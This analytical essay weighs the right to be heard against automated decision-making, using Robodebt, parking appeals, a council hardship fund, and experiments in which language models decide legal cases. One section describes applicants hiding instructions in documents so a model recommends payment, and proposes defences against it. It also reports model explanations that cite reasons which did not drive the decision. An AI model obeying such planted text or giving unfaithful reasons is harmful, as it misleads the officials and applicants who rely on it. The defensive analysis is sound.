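Officials cited the invitation to reply in defence of the scheme. A government lawyer advised in 2017 that the department could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if someone had supplied nothing better. Officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating, that they had added the chance to correct the data in response to earlier legal doubts. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, this was untrue, because that chance had always been part of the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman,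 and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. In 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady, and an unanswered letter does not provide that evidence.

When a recipient called Masterton went to the Federal Court, the department used other evidence to reduce her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. A second court case made the government give up averaging. The government paid refunds and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

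### Parking penalties and the people who challenge them

English parking penalties also start from a limited record, usually an enforcement officer's notes or a camera image. Sales said in 2023 that drivers rarely take the chance to offer special reasons for cancelling a fine. The figures suggest that how often they do depends on the stage of the process.

Under the *Civil Enforcement of Road Traffic Contraventions (Representations and Appeals) (England) Regulations 2022*, a vehicle's owner can tell the council that one of several listed grounds applies, such as having already sold the car. They can also argue that there are "compelling reasons" to cancel the penalty whether or not any ground applies, which works like an open flag. The council must consider what the owner sends and reply within 56 days. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having accepted the owner's case, and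 it must cancel the penalty. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the recipient bore the consequences of silence.

An owner the council turns down can appeal to an independent adjudicator, who has less freedom than the council. The adjudicator must allow the appeal if a listed ground applies, but if there are only compelling reasons, the adjudicator can recommend cancellation but not order it. London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 237 such recommendations in 2024–25, compared with 10,750 refused parking appeals. Councils accepted 100, rejected 87, and let 90 take effect by default. (These add up to 277, perhaps because some councils were answering recommendations from the year before.) A driver who stopped on a yellow line because her passenger was having a seizure therefore has her best chance with the council.

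Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* gives figures for each stage in 2024–25.

| Stage | Number | Share of all notices | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty notices issued | 78,540 | 100% | – |
| Informal challenges | 25,095 | 32% | 6,405 |
| Formal representations | 3,198 | 4% | 2,151 |
| Appeals to the tribunal | 54 | 0.07% | 24 |

Almost a third of the notices led to an informal challenge, but the share varies by area. Devon County Council's *Overturned Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs)* reports 8,397 decided informal challenges against 65,500 notices, or 13%, and 39% of those challenges succeeded. Appeals to a tribunal are much less common. Moran's *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually* (2025) reports that London issued 9,462,185 notices for parking and other traffic contraventions in 2024–25. London's tribunal registered 48,484 appeals, about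 one for every 200 notices.

Drivers won 49% of the parking appeals decided in London. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) gives a figure of 36% for Wales and the rest of England. In both areas, just under 59% of the successful appeals were uncontested by the council. One reason is that drivers sometimes send evidence the council has never seen, such as medical records or proof that they sold the car. Gateshead Council cancelled 15.5% of its notices in 2024–25. Where it recorded a reason, the most common was that the driver later produced a valid ticket that had not been visible in the car. As with Ms K's sister, the original record could not show a relevant fact.

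These success rates do not show how many unchallenged penalties were wrong. People with good evidence are more likely to challenge, so the share of wrong penalties is probably lower among those who stay silent, but nobody has measured it. The trend among appellants is also hard to interpret. London's success rate for parking appeals fell from 54.9% to 49.4% in a year when more people appealed. London Councils, quoted by The Independent, credits boroughs with presenting better evidence and handling earlier challenges better, but the rate would also have fallen if the extra appellants had weaker cases.

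The discount for quick payment gives drivers a reason to stay silent. In Southend, owners paid 47,232 penalties at half price, within 14 days. Someone who gives up the discount on a £70 penalty to contest it will pay nothing if she wins and £70 if she loses, instead of a certain £35. Contesting saves her money on average only if she has a better than even chance of winning. A driver with a 40% chance of showing that the penalty is wrong would do better financially to pay the £35, and if she does, the council won't hear her argument.

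### How many errors remain

Ms K's council can count the people who flag something and those who then succeed, but not the people who should have flagged something and didn't. Suppose its software refuses 10,000 people, and 300 of these refusals are wrong because of a fact that the form doesn't record. The software's confidence scores cannot pick out these 300, since their recorded data look like everyone else's. If 40% of them raise a flag, as do 5% of the other 9,700, officials receive 120 + 485 = 605 cases. If officials recognise 90% of the valid flags, they correct 108 errors. Of the 192 that remain, officials missed 12 and nobody flagged the other 180.

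Call the take-up among the 300 people t, the share of the other 9,700 who flag f, and the share of valid flags that reviewers recognise r. Then:

referrals = 300t + 9,700f

errors left = 300(1 − tr)

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, and allows 20 minutes for each review.

| Assumption | Referrals | Hours of review | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
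| 40% take-up, 5% unfounded flags | 605 | 202 | 108 | 192 |
| Take-up falls to 20% | 545 | 182 | 54 | 246 |
| Take-up rises to 80% | 725 | 242 | 216 | 84 |
| Unfounded flags fall to 2% | 314 | 105 | 108 | 192 |
| Unfounded flags rise to 20% | 2,060 | 687 | 108 | 192 |
| Reviewers recognise every valid flag | 605 | 202 | 120 | 180 |
| Everyone flags | 10,000 | 3,333 | 270 | 30 |

Take-up matters much more for the number of errors corrected. Each extra percentage point of take-up adds three referrals and corrects 2.7 errors, while each extra point of unfounded flags adds 97 referrals and corrects none. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 12 more errors than the council's current reviewers, because most people with a good argument never reach a reviewer.

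But the table assumes that the council hires enough staff for the workload. Suppose it has only 200 hours for reviews, enough to do 600 properly. If unfounded flags rise to 20%, officials have less than six minutes for each of the 2,060 cases. If they instead properly review 600 cases chosen at random, they correct about 31 errors rather than 108. So when staffing is fixed, unfounded flags do leave people like Ms K with wrong refusals.

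In the first row, 18% of flags succeed. A council manager could easily misread this as evidence that most flags waste officials' time and respond by making the flag harder to find, even though 64% of the errors remain.

Take-up can also vary widely around an average of 40%. If half of the 300 have help with their application, and 60% of that half flag an issue but only 20% of the other half do, officials correct 81 errors for people who had help and 27 for people who didn't. Take-up of tribunal reviews under Robodebt was probably uneven in this way. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* notes that asking for a review took confidence, capacity and some understanding of what the department had done, which was almost impossible to work out from its documents.

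### If everyone flags

Mr L has nothing to add to his eight answers, but he might sensibly raise a flag anyway. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that an official will pay him £400 out of sympathy or by mistake. Half an hour of writing then earns him £20 on average. If all 10,000 applicants reason this way, officials need 3,333 hours to review the flags, and they can no longer use them to identify the cases that need attention.

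Software has made flags easier to write. London Tribunals accepts the use of AI to research legal arguments but reports that some appeals cite invented cases. One appellant cited seven cases, five of which did not exist and two of which were about something else. Checking such an argument takes much longer than generating it.

Parking appeals suggest that free access does not always lead to heavy use. The London tribunal charges no fee, and it ordered appellants to pay an authority's costs in only 74 cases in 2024–25, yet relatively few penalties reach it. Losing the early-payment discount may deter people, and a hardship fund has no similar deterrent. Informal challenges are a more worrying comparison for Ms K's council. Southend rejected 8,300 of them, more than 11% of the notices that it did not cancel at that stage, so the assumed 5% of unfounded flags may be too low.

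A fee would reduce the number of flags, but charging people who are asking for help with their rent makes little sense. The council could penalise lies, but Mr L could flag his case without lying. It would be better to ask each applicant for a note giving one fact that the form has missed, and have an official spend two minutes checking whether the note contains one. Even if all 10,000 people wrote something, this would take 333 hours. If 785 notes passed (the 300 valid ones and 485 others), full reviews would take another 262 hours. The total of 595 hours is a lot of work, but less than a fifth of what reviewing everyone would take. An official reading quickly might, however, reject a vague note from someone with a good case.

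### Reaching people who stay silent

The council could remind everyone it is about to refuse that they can still add something. Suppose this raises take-up from 40% to 60% but also doubles unfounded flags to 10%. Officials would get 545 more cases and correct 54 more errors, with about three hours and 20 minutes of work for each additional error corrected. At £30 an hour, the council would spend about £100 to correct a wrong refusal worth £400, which seems reasonable.

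An adviser who knows the fund's rules can be more selective. If advisers achieved the same rise in take-up without adding any unfounded flags, officials would have only 60 more cases and would spend about 22 minutes per corrected error. Advisers cost money, but they can also help people who would not understand a reminder. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support for vulnerable people and asked the government to consider a national phone line for advocates. It also asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. Services Australia, the agency that took over the department's work, says the government has accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

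A reminder should explain what the council will do with each possible answer, and what it will do if it gets none. It should include a phone number and not assume that everyone is online. Nearly 95% of appellants to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal use its online system from start to finish, but 5.6% of appeals arrived by post or email in 2025–26, up from 4.6% the year before.

Some people will not answer any letter. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended recording on a person's file any circumstances likely to affect their ability to respond, and not letting that note expire automatically. If the council knew from an earlier contact that an applicant struggles to read, an official could phone her before the software refused her application.

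The council could estimate how many errors it is missing by checking refusals at random. In the first row of the table, 9,395 people are refused without having flagged anything, and 180 of those refusals are wrong. If officials phoned 200 of these people, they would expect to find about four errors. That would suggest about 190 in the whole group, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 470. This would be enough to show that the problem exists, but not whether a new reminder had reduced it. With 1,000 calls, which would take 333 hours, the range would narrow to roughly 110 to 280. The council could spread these calls over a year, as long as it chose people at random rather than picking those who looked most deserving.

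Authorities still have to decide what happens when someone says nothing. Before taking money from a person, an authority should have to gather its own evidence, as the Australian officials did when they asked employers for details. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that staff not try to recover a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to.

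A hardship fund cannot apply the same rule and pay everyone who stays silent. Paying all 9,395 of them £400 each would cost about £3.8 million, of which £72,000 would go to the 180 who should have been paid. The council has to refuse most of them using the information it has, but it can make refusals easy to reopen.

Parking law does something similar for drivers who say they never received a notice. They can make a statement to a court. The court then stops enforcement without first checking whether the statement is true, and an adjudicator decides whether they may appeal. London Tribunals received 5,755 such referrals in 2024–25, including from people who said a council had never answered them. Some had not followed the correct procedure, and adjudicators issued 773 directions to pay. Ms K's council could go further and let anyone it has refused add a missing fact within six months, without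 having to explain why they did not mention it the first time.

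## Whether a language model can do the hearing

Every flag so far has gone to an official because the council's software could not use what an applicant wrote. In 2025 Sales described automated systems as programs that apply rigid criteria to whatever a user enters. That fits a points table but not a language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and can process and produce ordinary writing. Such a model could compare Ms K's note about her sister with the fund's rules and write a reply.

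The council might use a model to sort the notes, draft decisions for officials, or make the decisions. If the model only sorts the notes and misreads Ms K's, her note may never reach Mr D. If it drafts the decision, he has a chance to spot the mistake before he signs. If it makes the decision, probably nobody will notice the mistake unless she complains.

### Sorting what people write

Reading 10,000 notes at two minutes each would take officials about 333 hours. A model could do this first reading and send officials the notes that seem to contain a fact missing from the form.

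Public authorities have published little about using models this way. The nearest test is in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, some of them 50 pages or longer. The trial ran in two eight-week rounds during 2024. The summaries were used by 60 caseworkers in the first round and 45 in the second, while 15 in each round worked without them. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript.

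Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions and found their quality similar with and without the tool. But the caseworkers had never received the faulty summaries, so the comparison does not show whether they would have noticed the faults. In a survey of the first round, 23% of the 26 users who answered, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Some disliked that the summaries did not cite where in the transcript each point came from.

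Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a less favourable figure from the news outlet Context: half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. According to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, the tool used a model based on GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

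In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), an MP asks how the Home Office will keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. The minister first assures the MP that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. This is true of the final choice, but a caseworker who relies on a summary with a missing fact decides without that fact. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes a legal opinion that objects to this tool and to another that summarises policy on applicants' home countries, because both "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" when they could have indexed or organised the original. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of a further risk of misinterpretation if the person's first language is not English.

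Ms K's council can avoid some of this, because her note is only a few sentences long and needs no summary. The model could send Mr D the note as she wrote it and highlight the sentence that seems to matter. The main remaining risk to applicants would be that the model fails to pass on their notes.

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 notes contain a relevant fact, and the model overlooks 9% of them, which is the share of faulty summaries, used here for want of a better figure. The council would then refuse 27 people who had told it the relevant fact. If the council instead set the model to refer any doubtful note to an official, the model might refer 1,500 notes, including 297 of the 300. Officials could check these in 50 hours, at two minutes each, and the number of people refused this way would fall to three.

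A model can also ask questions. If Ms K writes only that things are hard at the moment, it could ask what makes them hard and then, once she mentions her sister, how caring for her affects Ms K's life. Unlike the guided questions on a form, its next question can depend on an answer nobody expected.

### Drafting the answer

Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the state's plan to have AI draft rulings on these appeals. Under the plan, the referee holds the hearing by video and software transcribes it. A Google tool then compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision.

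Nevada's contract with Google required that state staff judge nine out of ten of the tool's decisions correct. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the agency tested the tool on old appeals, and reaching that level took longer than expected. At times the tool cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director said staff had fixed both problems. In March 2026 the agency was weeks away from using the tool. A later opinion article, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, says that the agency has since begun using it and that people cannot opt out.

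At exactly 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught 80 of those, 20 people would receive a wrong ruling, and if they caught half, 50 would. Whether that is acceptable is hard to judge without knowing how often referees make mistakes when they write their own rulings. The time saved is also uncertain. The tool takes five minutes, and the agency expects the human check to add 10 to 30 more. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the simplest appeals might take longer than before.

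The overlooked documents matter most for the right to be heard. A draft that leaves out a document can still look complete and can reach the correct result while ignoring the appellant's main point. Nevada has some protection against this because the referee was at the hearing and may remember what the draft omits. Mr D would have only Ms K's note and perhaps a phone call.

The council could help Mr D by having the model start the draft with a list of Ms K's points, in her words, with the council's answer beside each one. If the draft had no answer to her point about bus fares, he would see a gap. He could also write down his own view before opening the draft, as he might with a score. Otherwise he may sign because he finds nothing wrong with the text, which takes less thought than working out an answer to each of her points.

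### How models decide legal cases

The best evidence on models as decision-makers comes from experiments. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes writers who think language models are already "good enough" for judges to seriously consider using them to help interpret legal texts. It is harder to say whether a model would be good enough to decide a case by itself.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. An officer had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his support towards the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that required this proof, and others received one that did not. The officer was also described either as a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or as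 an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal, which should not have affected the legal question.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured the officer, and his character made no significant difference. The judges discounted the precedent and favoured the sympathetic, remorseful officer. When the precedent supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Law students in another experiment behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

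*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) is a follow-up that used newer models and a more ordinary dispute. A passenger was seriously injured in a friend's car, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would limit the award to $250,000, but Nebraska law would not. A judge in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment took to be the state where both people lived.

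| Decision-maker | Followed the law, as the experiment defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they might do better in court. Posner and Saran also doubt that all the judges' departures from the expected answer were errors. Under the South Dakota test, judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct occurred, where the parties live, and where their relationship is centred. A judge who chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there may have weighed these factors differently without misapplying the test. Some judges may also have thought it unjust to limit the award to someone with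 such injuries. The judges applied the limit in 31% of cases, while the expected answers required it in 46%.

A hardship fund is closer to South Dakota's test than to Wyoming's rule. GPT-5 gave the expected answer under both, in all 200 runs. Such consistency would help Ms K and her neighbour get the same treatment on the same facts. But if a model treats the usual answer as the only one available, the council is still fettering its discretion. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 would do that, because the strength of the reason for an exception never varied.

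A model that disregarded the officer's remorse might still take account of Ms K's sister, because the remorse was legally irrelevant, while unpaid care bears directly on hardship. In the car accident case, GPT-5 responded correctly every time to the facts that did matter.

### Checking that an argument makes a difference

These experiments suggest that the council can test whether a model has considered an argument by changing one thing in an application and seeing whether the decision changes. Adding a relevant argument should sometimes change the decision, but rewording that argument should not.

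Suppose the fund now deducts care costs from income. The £90 a month that Ms K spends on her sister then raises her score from 52 to 60, and the model correctly approves a payment. The council could try these variations on her note.

| Change to the note | What the model should decide |
|---|---|
| None, but the model processes it again | Pay her |
| She makes the same points with poor spelling and grammar | Pay her |
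| She adds that her sister enjoys gardening | Pay her |
| She leaves out the care costs | Refuse her |
| She spends £40 a month instead of £90 | Refuse her |

The last change checks that the model uses the amount and doesn't simply respond to the mention of a sister.

The council needs to run unchanged notes again because models can be inconsistent. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers when asked the same legal question again. Some models were unstable on up to half the questions, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. Other studies they cite found that small changes in wording could produce markedly different answers. But GPT-5's results did not change when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment and should consider sympathy directly. However, they tested only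 one dispute, and the arguments prepared for both sides were tidier than most applicants would write.

Suppose the council tests 100 notes, and four decisions change when the model processes the same notes again. If five change after somebody rewrites the notes in poor English, the difference may be chance. If 30 change, the model is treating people differently because of how they write.

The council also has to vary the relevant facts, as GPT-4.1's results show. The model followed the law in every South Dakota case and in no Wyoming case, perhaps because it always favoured the state where both people lived. Anyone who checked only its South Dakota decisions would have found no errors, even though the difference between the two states' laws had no effect on its answers.

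An unchanged result doesn't prove that the model ignored an argument. Officials considered everything British Oxygen put to them and still refused the grants. The council should therefore test borderline cases, where a good argument could change the result. Where the fund has no fixed policy, experienced officials may disagree about which cases are borderline. They could still agree that rewording a note shouldn't change the result, and that care costs should never count against an applicant.

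Such tests have an advantage over checks on human officials. The council can delete Ms K's note and run her application again to see what difference the note made. It cannot test Mr D this way, because he would still remember the note.

### Reasons that sound right

Reading a model's explanation is a weaker check. In one variation of the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should consider sympathy too. The remorseful officer still did no better than the unrepentant one. The effect of precedent disappeared, yet 89% of the explanations still referred to it. Someone who read only the explanations could easily have concluded that precedent was determining the results.

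The human judges' explanations were no better in this respect. The officer's character affected their decisions, but none of them mentioned sympathy. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite of what they had decided, probably because they were in a hurry. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's original 100 decisions.

Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue in *What's in the Box?* that the law requires a legal explanation of a decision, which connects the facts to the rules so that the person can understand and challenge the result. They argue that it does not require an account of what caused the decision inside a machine, just as it does not require a scan of an official's brain. They think automated decisions should meet the same standard as human ones.

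That standard works well for an appeal. If the letter says that the council does not count care for someone who lives elsewhere, Ms K can argue that the rule is wrong, whatever produced the letter. But the right to be heard also requires someone to consider her argument before the decision, and a plausible paragraph in the letter is not evidence that anyone did. Sales thinks courts could be less reluctant to accept reasons given after an automated decision, because automated systems often struggle to give reasons at the time. He would still want courts to examine those reasons carefully, especially if the official responsible cannot explain the result. A language model can produce reasons immediately, so there is no excuse for giving them late, but it also makes it easier to supply reasons that had no part in the decision.

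### Text aimed at the software

Unlike a points table, a language model may also mistake part of the applicant's note for an instruction, because it receives both the note and the council's instructions as text. An applicant, or someone who sells ready-made applications, could include a passage telling the model to recommend payment, and could hide it in a document so that an official who opened the document would see nothing unusual.

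The council cannot delete everything that tells the decision-maker what to do, because that would also remove requests like "Please count my bus fares", which belong in a representation. The council can extract the text from each document and show Mr D everything the model received, including anything hidden. It can also plant instructions in invented applications to test whether they work, but neither measure will catch every attempt to manipulate the model.

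If the model only sorts the notes, a hidden instruction gets the applicant a few minutes of an official's time, which she could have had by writing an honest note, but if the model also makes the decision, the instruction might get her £400. The council can limit the harm by not letting the model that processes the notes make payments.

### Comparing drafts blind

Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test" to ensure that automated decisions meet the human standard of explanation. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the machine. In the administrative version, an authority may use the software's decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones.

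An official and the software could each draft a decision on Ms K's application. A senior colleague, who doesn't know who or what produced each draft, would finalise the more convincing one. The software would then learn from the final decisions, and it wouldn't repeat old decisions forever because officials would keep contributing new ones. But if Mr D has to draft a decision in every case, the council saves none of his time. It could make this comparison only in a random sample of cases, or give some cases to officials and the rest to the software and send both sets of drafts to the same senior colleague.

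Blind comparison prevents the senior official from favouring a draft because a person or a machine wrote it. It is less clear that the drafts should be indistinguishable. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99% of its explanations and the judges in 61% of theirs, and GPT-4o's explanations were about 50% longer. A careful reader might have identified its drafts by how regularly they cited the law, but that would not be a good reason to reject them. If the council's officials usually write "we have considered everything you told us", software could pass the test by copying that sentence. Asking the senior official which draft answers the applicant better would be more useful than asking which one a human wrote.

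Even then, the senior official sees only the finished text. Both drafts might discuss Ms K's sister convincingly even if she made no difference to the result. The council should therefore combine the blind comparison with the changed applications described above, which test whether the argument affected the decision.

### Whether a person has to listen

Even if a model passes all these tests and pays Ms K because of her care costs, some legal scholars would say that nobody has heard her. Sales quotes Matthew Groves, who says that empathy, decency and open-mindedness "are human responses" and that the law gives effect to them by requiring fairness. He also draws on Karen Yeung's argument that a hearing lets people experience being listened to by another human being, who can acknowledge what they are going through. Sales concludes that people should keep reviewing the output of automated systems,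 at least in some areas.

Cary Coglianese, an American administrative lawyer, agrees that automation could leave out something important, but he would prefer the courts to develop a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision. He thinks existing American administrative law can mostly accommodate automated decisions, which may be more accurate and consistent than human ones. He cites a study of one social security office where the most active judges' rates of granting benefits ranged from under 10% to over 90%. A right to a human decision would preserve such differences, and the human might not be kind. Courts could instead require an agency to offer people contact with an official when the stakes are high, much as *Goldberg v Kelly* required a hearing before welfare payments stopped. He objects that *Mathews v Eldridge* gives almost no weight to listening or concern.

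Automation might free staff to do this. Coglianese cites an estimate that American federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, less than an hour a week. If software did most of the paperwork, Ms K might get a proper conversation instead of 96 seconds of a tired official's attention.

But the conversation must be able to affect the decision. If the official who phones Ms K has no more say than the nurses in Arkansas did, Ms K may feel better but still has not had a hearing. The official needs at least the power to add what she says to the file and require a new decision and, in an unusual case, the power to make the new decision personally.

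The importance of a human listener also depends on why hearings matter. If the aim is accuracy, a model that responds correctly to Ms K's argument may serve her better than an official who skims it. Using the model arguably also respects her as someone who can explain herself, since her explanation changed the result. That argument is harder to defend if she loses. In *Doody*, the House of Lords expected the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working" when he set a prisoner's minimum term. No official could do that for Ms K if none had thought about her case.

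Applicants may differ in whether they want a person or a machine to hear them. Human oversight made no detectable difference in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, and some applicants may find it easier to tell a machine about their debts. Others, particularly those asking for mercy, may want a person to know what has happened to them. The council could let applicants choose, as long as choosing a person did not mean waiting months longer.

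It should also tell them who or what considered their note. A model could open Ms K's refusal with "I was sorry to read about your sister's situation", and this might comfort her. The council should not send that sentence under Mr D's name unless he has read the note.
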